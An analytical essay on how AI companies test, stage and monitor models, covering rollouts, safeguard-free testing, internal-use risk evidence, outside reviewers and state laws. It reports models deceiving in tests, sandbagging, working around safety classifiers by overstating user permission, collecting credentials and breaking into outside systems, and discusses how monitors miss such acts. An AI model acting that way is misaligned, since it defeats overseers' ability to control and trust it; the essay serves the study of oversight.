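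A short first stage does little harm and can prevent most of the damage from a faulty update. Meyers testified that CrowdStrike had sent out updates for about a decade without another such incident, so the $5.4 billion loss averages roughly $540 million a year. If waiting an hour before each full release would have prevented that loss, the wait would have been worthwhile unless it also let through attacks costing customers more than $540 million a year. Nobody has published an estimate of that cost, and one disaster is a poor basis for an average. But an hour's delay to the 19 July file would probably have mattered little, since CrowdStrike sent it to gather information about possible new attack techniques.

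The first stage should last longer when faults take longer to detect. A crash is obvious within minutes, and a computer can report it automatically. Hateful replies take longer to find because a person or a classifier has to check them. If xAI had first applied the July update to only 1% of @grok's replies, the other 99% would have been free of the old instructions while staff investigated. This would have helped on 8 July, when at least three hours passed between the first bad replies that xAI noticed and the shutdown.

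The May 2025 Grok incident needed a different defence, a staged rollout enforced by software, because an employee who can bypass review can probably bypass a voluntary rollout too. The fault would then have been easy to find, since anyone who asked Grok about baseball might have received an answer about South Africa.

A company can also reserve the fast path for changes that switch something off or restore an earlier configuration. These are usually safer than new instructions because customers have already used the result, but they can still cause problems. In August 2025, Anthropic removed an old workaround and exposed a deeper bug in its servers. CrowdStrike has given up some speed by letting customers choose a delay, which Meyers said the company could not override even for a serious threat.

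Releasing a change to employees first works well for a fault like CrowdStrike's, which would have crashed their computers as readily as anyone else's. It would have been less useful for Grok in July 2025 unless some employees had deliberately tagged the bot in threads full of extremist posts. Testing the change on a small random share of replies on X would have covered such threads even if no one had thought of them.

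## Safety tests run on a version the public does not get

A company can also test one version of a model, publish the results and release another. Meta did this in April 2025 with Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. That test measured popularity, but safety testers also often test a version that differs from the one customers get.

### Llama 4 Maverick's two rankings

LMArena is a website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes. When Meta announced its Maverick model, a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" ranked second. Meta had tuned this version for conversation and released a different one for download. LMArena then added the public version, which ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark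 rankings*.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena complained that Meta had not interpreted the site's policy as LMArena expected companies to, and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena tightened its policies and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder (2025) noted that the experimental version's answers in these comparisons were longer, had more formatting and often used emoticons.

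Meta replied that it experiments with many variants and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised models, and that Meta had correctly labelled its entry "experimental". But readers couldn't tell from the label that the score belonged to a model they couldn't get. A developer who chose Maverick for its second place would have downloaded the public version, which ranked 32nd.

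Meta had also entered many other variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private Meta models on LMArena's overall leaderboard and another 16 on its image leaderboard. The researchers found them by crawling the site, where the models had names like "deep-inertia".

Trying many variants is a sensible way to develop a model, but it inflates the best score. Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and chance in the voting gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. A company that publishes only that score will overstate the variant's quality, even if it releases that same variant. If it releases a different one, customers also miss any real improvement from the tuning.

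Safety testers usually have better reasons for using a different version. AI companies often disclose the difference in a system card, a report on a model's tests that they publish at release. Testers may have an earlier copy of the model, a copy without safeguards, or the model without the product's harness and system prompt.

### Testing an earlier snapshot

A snapshot is a copy of a model saved during training. Outside testers need time to work, so a company that wants their results before the launch may have to give them a snapshot of the unfinished model.

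OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes results from two outside organisations that tested what OpenAI called a "near-final, representative" version of the model. Irregular, a security lab, tested its hacking skills. The model solved 5 of 11 long attack scenarios, while GPT-5.2 had solved 1. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found that GPT-5.4 behaved deceptively about 1% of the time when nothing in the test encouraged it to.

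Irregular's result probably applies to the finished model. A short final stage of training is unlikely to remove much hacking skill, and a company can allow for a small increase by treating the result as slightly too low.

Apollo's result is less likely to hold for the finished model, because late training can easily change a model's manner and its willingness to do things. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered people noticeably more than the version that replaced it, which was about a month older. If the last stage of GPT-5.4's training had raised the deception rate from 1% to 2%, testers would have needed about 2,300 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Repeating part of the test on the finished model would at least reveal a large change.

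Anthropic says that the evaluations in its recent system cards use the final snapshots unless it says otherwise, although its outside testers may receive other versions. Even a test of the final snapshot can go out of date, because a model can evidently change after its release and keep the same name. OpenAI notes that its scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the scores it published at launch.

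### Testing without safeguards

A model that refuses to answer a question may still know the answer. OpenAI had this problem when it gave GPT-5.4 a multiple-choice test on practical knowledge relevant to making biological weapons. Experts had scored 80%. The model scored higher than the experts if every refusal counted as a correct answer and lower if not, so the test couldn't establish whether it knew more than they did.

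Testers can avoid this problem by using a version that doesn't refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, made during training. On a test of running online influence campaigns, this version scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk from manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to distinguish between strong models, and because the people being influenced were simulated.

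Companies test a model without safeguards to estimate the most it could do, which helps them decide how strong the safeguards need to be. A failure of the safeguards will do little damage if the model can't help anyone make a weapon even without them, but if it can, the company is relying on the safeguards to prevent serious harm.

Even with the safeguards removed, the estimate may be too low. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, because better prompts, more training or longer runs might bring out abilities that its testers missed. A model may also deliberately underperform. Apollo found that GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 6 percentage points on one test when the model had an incentive to do badly, though it did not underperform without an explicit goal.

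Such a test also does not measure how well the safeguards work. A company can learn that only by attacking the safeguards in the version customers will get.

Rates of misbehaviour are harder to interpret. They may be higher in the test than in the product, because a safeguard would have stopped some of the bad actions, or lower, because some misbehaviour can occur only when safeguards are present. For example, Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. A test without classifiers or permission checks could not have produced these cases. Together with a few related cases, they made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored.

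### Testing the bare model

Customers nearly always use a model through a product that adds a system prompt, tools and filters. A test that omits these can overstate or understate how dangerous the product is.

Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI used the deployment simulation method described earlier to estimate how often the model would break its content rules. OpenAI predicted that 99.9534% of responses would comply with the policy on harassment, so about 47 in every 100,000 would not. This figure covers the model alone, and OpenAI expected customers to see fewer violations because other parts of the product block some of them. Overestimating the violations customers see does little harm when a company is deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. It matters more to someone estimating how much harassment ChatGPT produces, because the figure doesn't show how much the other protections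 block.

The system prompt can make a large difference too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the models had become worse in some ways at responding to people who discussed suicide and self-harm. Anthropic says it largely dealt with this and some child-safety problems by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat website. Three months later, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt again improved its behaviour.

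The results with the system prompt are the relevant ones for people who use claude.ai. But many people use Claude through apps from other companies, which access the model through Anthropic's API and write their own system prompts. If a developer doesn't include similar instructions, the app's users get something closer to the model without the prompt. Anthropic was right to also plan a fix in training, because only that would reach everyone.

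The gap between the tested version and the public one is wider for agents. OpenAI used to train GPT models to follow one policy on when to ask for confirmation while operating a computer. With GPT-5.4, it began sending the policy in a system message, which developers can adapt for their own apps. A test without that message would not show when ChatGPT asks before buying something or deleting a file, and a test with OpenAI's standard message would reveal little about an app whose developer had changed the policy.

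A prompt can also make a model worse. Anthropic found that limits on message length in Claude Code's prompt lowered its score on one evaluation by 3%. Tests of the model without that prompt would not have detected the drop.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models make it easier to see which test results apply to the public. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend important software. The two models have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but Mythos has looser safeguards. The same is true of the current versions, which Anthropic released in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

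Fable's main extra safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user got a notice. The classifiers also looked for attempts to copy the model's abilities.

| Test result | Version tested | Whether it applies to Fable |
| --- | --- | --- |
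| Ordinary coding and writing | Either | Yes, when no classifier triggers |
| Skill at hacking or biology | Mythos | Only for someone who gets past the safeguards |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | Mythos | Probably, except when the fallback model answers |
| Resistance to attacks on the safeguards | Fable | Yes, until Anthropic changes them |

Test results on ordinary work transfer well to the public version. Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions, and the company said the two models performed effectively the same in those sessions. But Saxton (2026), in *Judge the whole stack, not the model card*, wrote that writers and analysts barely noticed the classifiers, while developers doing security-related work ran into them constantly. With the 5.1 models, paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reported that Fable scored 5.1 points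 below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, where the safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

Anthropic published a graph in which Fable 5's classifiers stopped it from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. For that test, Anthropic had set Fable to block requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and nobody had tried to evade the classifiers. The public version did pass them on, and the system card accordingly reports that Fable 5 performed much like Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. The graph is good evidence that the classifiers recognise plain requests for help with hacking, but it understates the help a customer would have got.

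Anthropic had to test Fable with the safeguards on to find out whether attackers could evade the classifiers. It offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on almost any request. They found none in over 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards one in a short initial test. The same tests on Mythos 5 would have been pointless because its hacking safeguards were off.

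Anthropic measured misaligned behaviour on Mythos 5 and concluded that Fable 5 would behave similarly because it has the same underlying model. This is reasonable when that model writes the answer, but it doesn't cover answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found in June to be about equally well behaved. But with the 5.1 models, according to paddo, every successful attack in one set of Anthropic's tests succeeded against the fallback model. Testers who used only Mythos would have missed all of these attacks and thought the public version was safer than it was.

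Biology results for Mythos apply mainly to vetted researchers and to anyone who defeats Fable's safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise with Mythos 5.2. Of 16 people working on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had serious practical problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to the products and tools they used. With better tools, they might have got more out of the same model, so even a test on Mythos may understate what it can do.

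Mythos also has more than one configuration. According to the 5.1 system card, Anthropic tested Mythos without safeguards, but vetted customers receive it with "more permissive" ones. In June, Anthropic planned to give some biologists a version with the biology safeguards removed and the hacking safeguards still on. A test result from Mythos without any safeguards would overstate what those biologists could do with it, at least in hacking.

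### When the safeguards change after the test

Soon after the June launch, Anthropic suspended access to both models. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. Many users decided the model had become less intelligent.

Fable 5's score on one set of debugging tasks fell from 86.2 to 25.9, but Saxton explains that only three of the twelve tasks reached the model. The classifier sent the other nine to a different model, and the benchmark scored each of them zero. If all twelve tasks counted equally, a model that solved all three would have scored only 25.

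The score of 25.9 was therefore a poor measure of Fable's ability. It was also a poor measure of the product, because a customer with the same nine problems would have received answers from the fallback model, and some of those answers would probably have worked. The testers should have graded those answers if they wanted to measure what customers got. For Fable's own ability, they should have graded only the three tasks that reached it, or used Mythos.

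The new classifier also made some of Anthropic's results out of date. The tests of what Fable 5 could do when no classifier triggered still applied, because the weights had not changed. But Anthropic had used the old classifiers when it found that 95% of sessions had no fallback, and when it tested resistance to jailbreaks. A stricter classifier probably made the product harder to attack. A company that changes its safeguards should repeat the tests that measured them, though it doesn't have to repeat every test.

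### The risks of testing without safeguards

A capable model can do harm during a test, and turning off its safeguards removes protections that might have prevented it. In July 2026, OpenAI had an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while safeguards were off. OpenAI says its production guardrails would have flagged the conduct. The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident that month during a test with safeguards off.

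In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behavior in hacking tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later reviewed the reasoning behind that estimate. The card also reports that an external tester saw Mythos 5.1 read files outside its test environment, which Anthropic considered a minor incident.

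Testing without safeguards is still worthwhile despite these risks, because a company that never does it has to guess how much its safeguards prevent. But the test environment then has to provide the protection the safeguards would have given. Testers can restrict what the model can reach, have someone watch the run, and stop it if the model goes beyond its task.

Testers can also leave the classifiers running but have them only record what they would have blocked. One run then provides an estimate of the model's abilities and some evidence about the safeguards. If a company says its usual protections would have caught something, it can check by running them on the record of the test. But the record can't show what the model would have done after being blocked. It might have given up or looked for a way around the block, as Mythos 5.1 occasionally did at Anthropic. Testers can find that out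 only by running the test with blocking turned on.

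## Safety claims that rest on use inside the company

Anthropic monitored what Mythos 5.1 did for the company's own employees and found that the model occasionally worked around its safeguards. AI companies now cite such monitoring, and their general experience of using a model, in formal arguments that its risks are low. Employees often give the most capable models more freedom than customers do, so a record of internal use without serious trouble is real evidence of low risk. But outsiders can't examine that record, so they depend on what the company monitored and what it agrees to publish.

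### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes system cards with its releases. It also publishes risk reports, which cover its models as of a given date, including any that only employees can use. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes the situation as of 15 July. It deals mainly with Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall. The company had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

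The report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. Anthropic's concern is that a model working inside an organisation could use its access to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research, and so make a later disaster more likely. Anthropic considers eight ways this could happen. Six would begin inside an AI company like Anthropic. For example, a model might do safety research badly on purpose or hide flaws in code for a later model to exploit. The other two involve rival AI developers and governments. The main source of the danger is therefore employees' use of the models, which is also one of the main sources of evidence about it.

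| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's conclusion | What internal use contributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Already known | It exists, but the expected harm is low | Examples of misbehaviour that staff or monitors have seen |
| Unknown, and limited to certain situations | The expected harm is low, and Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe | Monitoring that would probably catch one of several attempts |
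| Unknown, severe and present almost everywhere | Very unlikely, but Anthropic is less sure it could prevent a catastrophe | Experience with earlier models, which showed nothing like it |

Evidence from internal use is most convincing when it reveals a fault. In February, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as the model its employees used most. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a passage saying that the model had aggressively collected authentication tokens, the credentials that let a program into an account, during a pilot inside the company. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, which staff used heavily for coding and generating data, was willing to misbehave to finish difficult tasks. In rare cases, earlier versions had also hidden what they were doing. Anthropic thought none of this raised the risk of serious harm very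 much, and outsiders who disagree still know what the models did.

It is harder to draw conclusions from what staff have not seen. Anthropic argues, in part, that a misaligned model would probably try something harmful more than once, that some attempts would happen where the company monitors, and that the company would catch at least one and respond. If Anthropic had a 30% chance of noticing each attempt, and the attempts were independent, its chance of noticing at least one out of ten would be 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. But the attempts may not be independent. If all ten happen on a system that nobody monitors, the chance is zero. Repetition also doesn't help if the first attempt does irreversible damage, a case Anthropic addresses separately.

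The argument also assumes that the models can't hide misbehavior well. The first claim in Anthropic's case is that they are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. Several later claims depend on this one. If it is wrong, an absence of incidents could mean either that the models behave well or that they are good at avoiding detection.

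Anthropic also disclosed gaps in its coverage. The contents list of thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critical commentary, includes an instance of unmonitored agents that had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on chats with Anthropic's contractors for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The contractor gap concerns misuse by people rather than misalignment, but it shows that work done for the company can go that long without a safeguard that applies to customers.

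### METR's review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at the nonprofit evaluator METR, read the internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the rating would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

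This endorsement is much weaker than it first appears. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that doesn't show that a more capable model will be safe. Anthropic's employees are likely to be using the more capable model before anyone outside the company has reviewed it.

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to leave the examples out, since describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But people who read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring.

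Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. Its comments on the draft led METR to clarify some wording and improve a point of method, but not to change any of its conclusions. The review was fairly light. METR worked only from the internal report, so it could assess Anthropic's reasoning but could not check the underlying records for anything Anthropic had missed.

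On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while preparing material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

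In February, Anthropic called the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". The January incident had already happened, but the company did not identify it for another six months. Knowing about it might not have changed the rating, because the model had been given false information about where it was. Still, the record was clean partly because nobody had looked in the right place.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This search is far better evidence than the first, although it covers only one kind of incident and relies on Claude to judge the behaviour of Claude models.

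### Asking the staff

Anthropic also surveys its employees about how they use the models. The surveys provide some of the evidence for another part of its risk reports, on the danger that AI will automate AI research and speed it up too much for people to manage safely.

METR (2026) concluded in the spring that the February report did not adequately support Anthropic's claims about this danger. Anthropic planned revisions, and METR updated its review to account for them. In the updated review, METR had no complaint about how the company presented its evidence, but it recommended better surveys, with different framing, more respondents and more granular answer options.

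The precision of a staff survey depends heavily on the number of respondents. Suppose 5 out of 20 employees say a model could do a junior colleague's job. Even if the 20 are a random sample, the true share among all staff could plausibly be from 11% to 47%. With 50 out of 200, the range narrows to 20% to 31%. A larger survey would not correct for a leading question or for enthusiasts being more likely to reply.

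Employees answer these questions about the staff configuration, which has internal tools and newer models. That is appropriate here because any acceleration of Anthropic's research would happen in that configuration. Their answers would be a poor guide to how much Claude helps a customer.

METR had more information when it assessed the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, and even with extensive access it could not say for certain whether they had.

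### OpenAI's counts

In March 2026, OpenAI reported on how its coding agents had behaved when its own employees used them. It had monitored tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, IT Brief UK reported. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored.

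These figures are more useful than a general assurance because they include a rough total number of sessions. If there were 20 million sessions, about one in 20,000 led to a moderate alert, and the rate was lower in ordinary work. The uncovered 0.1% would be up to 20,000 sessions. If those sessions were much like the rest, they would have produced about one more alert. But if they all came from one team or one unusual tool, the alert rate elsewhere would be a poor guide to them. Outsiders can't tell how much the gap matters unless OpenAI describes it.

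OpenAI also said that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, and had found others they had not reported. This is a good sign for faults that employees can recognise, but it is less reassuring about faults that are hard to see, because a fault that neither the employee nor the monitor notices appears in neither record. The absence of any alert at the highest level also doesn't show that the true rate is zero.

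Four months later, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. The incident surprised OpenAI, which said on 18 August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The March figures could still be correct, since they covered an earlier period and a different activity, employees' coding work. But anyone who used them to judge OpenAI's agents in general would have been too optimistic.

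### A harsher test and a narrower one

Suppose an employee of an AI company asks an agent to speed up a training run, and a customer asks the same agent to tidy up a small shop's website. The employee's agent may be able to read unpublished research, start jobs on thousands of chips and change code that will train the next model. The customer's agent can damage the website. If the model tends to take more access than it needs, it can take much more in the first case and do the company much more harm.

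Employees may also use a stronger model, such as Model 2, which could do more with the same access. Anthropic therefore argues that misalignment is less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use of its models than through its own use, partly because customers tend to use them more conservatively. If a model behaves well with powerful tools and valuable systems, it is reasonable to expect that it won't seize control of anything on a customer's laptop.

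This reasoning works only for faults that can appear in both staff and public use. Anthropic's staff use Claude heavily for programming and generating data, and Codex accounts for nearly all the text that OpenAI's employees generate. Staff rarely ask a work tool for help with a nerve agent, or whether to stop taking their medication. Years of trouble-free programming would be very little evidence of how the model responds to such requests. OpenAI's update that made ChatGPT flatter users might not have alarmed people who were asking it to fix code.

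Red-teaming adds some deliberate misuse to the data, as it did in OpenAI's figures. But professional testers have limited time and try only the attacks they think of, while some members of the public will spend months looking for a way past one safeguard.

Internal use is also safer in some respects, because employees understand the system an agent is working on and another engineer may review the result before anything depends on it. A bad change that a reviewer at Anthropic rejects might go straight into use at a company with one programmer. Anthropic would record a harmless mistake, even though the model behaved the same way in both places.

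### Who can check

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that discussion of auditing AI companies was premature because the companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove. A rating of "low", for example, is hard to disprove. OpenAI's counts are closer to what Cotra wants because an auditor with access to the logs could repeat them.

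Reviewers have been getting more access. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot to assess the risks from agents used inside the four companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had gone further and given a METR team access similar to an employee's. It compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

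In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company should not edit evaluators' most important conclusions, and OpenAI took a similar position days later. But Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relayed a report that in early October both companies were still seeking strict control over what reviewers publish. They feared that reviewers would carry trade secrets to competitors. One idea under discussion was to stop reviewers from working at two companies at once. METR now works inside both, though it may use different people at each.

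Anthropic replied that evaluators it had already worked with decide for themselves what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by firms still getting to know its models. OpenAI denied wanting approval over entire reports.

| Reviewer | Access | What the company can do to the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's review of October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto it or redact any part |
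| METR's team at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Require narrow redactions, but not veto it |
| Evaluators new to Anthropic | Less than METR's | Review and approve it |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Within an agreed scope | Redact confidential details and ask for a delay |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic could not block METR's conclusions. That is an important protection, but redactions can still leave readers with little more than the conclusions. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for example, METR was free to give its main findings about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removal, and did so at the top of the page.

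Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a plausible reason, because the best evidence of how fast a company's research is moving probably includes the methods that make it fast. But METR said much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't assess those interpretations themselves, so they have to trust METR's. This is still better than relying on the company's word alone, since METR has less to gain from a favourable answer.

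Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Only another team with the same access could repeat an assessment whose main evidence is secret. OpenAI's decision to bring in four organisations might eventually allow this if their scopes overlap.

Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems. Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident while gathering transcripts for METR.

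### Models that stay inside

A company that doubts whether a model is safe for the public may keep it for its own use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI were both debating this. More than two dozen sources familiar with the discussions said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter, so the article is weak evidence of how common these fears are. It is better evidence that the debate is taking place, which neither company denied in its reply.

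An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how its own staff use the models. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

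Anthropic's statement is consistent with its risk report, in which most of the routes to catastrophe begin with a model working inside an AI company. Withholding a model from the public prevents customers from misusing it, but the people who give it the most access can still use it. It also prevents customers from finding the model's faults. Customers were the first to notice Claude Code's problems and ChatGPT's flattery, and they could complain in public. Employees who find a fault in an internal model normally report it to their employer, and the public may never hear of it unless the law requires the company to disclose it.

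Reviews timed to a product launch would miss a model that is never released. METR (2026) argued in June for assessing a whole company at regular intervals instead of once for each public release. Anthropic's August report already covers Model 2 in this way, even though customers may never use it.

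## What the law asks about models used only inside a company

California already requires the largest AI companies to tell the state about some risks from models that only their staff use, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, most duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and there is a serious argument that a model kept for research falls outside the rules altogether. No jurisdiction requires a company to report the date its employees start using a new model.

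### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue was over $500 million in the previous year.

The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

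Under SB 53, a company "deploys" a model when it makes it available to a third party, so giving it to employees doesn't count. Giving an outside tester access doesn't count either. The law requires the company to publish a transparency report for each new model by the day of deployment, so a model used only inside the company doesn't need one.

Other duties apply before release. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company assesses and manages the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively" or set a standard for the safeguards, so a company could comply by following a lenient framework.

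Every three months, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. A company that made no assessments would have nothing to summarise, though it might be breaking its own framework.

Companies file these summaries through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the public can't obtain them under the state's records law. SB 53 expressly lets officials share incident reports with the legislature and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries.

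The law also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents". Three of the four kinds involve harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

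A company must report an incident to the emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report only has to give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether internal use was involved.

These definitions did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, some running on an unreleased model, broke into Hugging Face. A deputy director of the emergency office told an August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena (2026) were less certain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but found it hard to argue that a hack with no injuries and limited financial harm demonstrated a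 materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported in August that the legislature might not have time to act before its session ended. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Such an order can't amend a statute, so only the legislature could change SB 53's definitions.

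### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definitions almost word for word. It also requires a published framework that covers internal use, and summaries of internal-use assessments every three months. The summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any different schedule.

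New York gives companies much less time to report an incident than California does. They have 72 hours from determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe it has. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. New York's office may also pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies, so someone able to act on them is more likely to read them.

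In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, regardless of the model's risk or whether it is released. The developer must renew the statement at least every two years. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but doesn't have to list its models.

### Federal moves against the state laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Kilpatrick Townsend's *From Transparency to Oversight* explained that the order does not itself override any state law, and that doing so would take further agency action or a court case.

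Congress could override these state laws. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would also stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. That description seems to fit both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A Senate draft would also override state AI laws and would impose a duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

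Neither draft had become law by mid-November. At that time, Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill from the new Congress would have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. For now, companies have to plan for both state laws.

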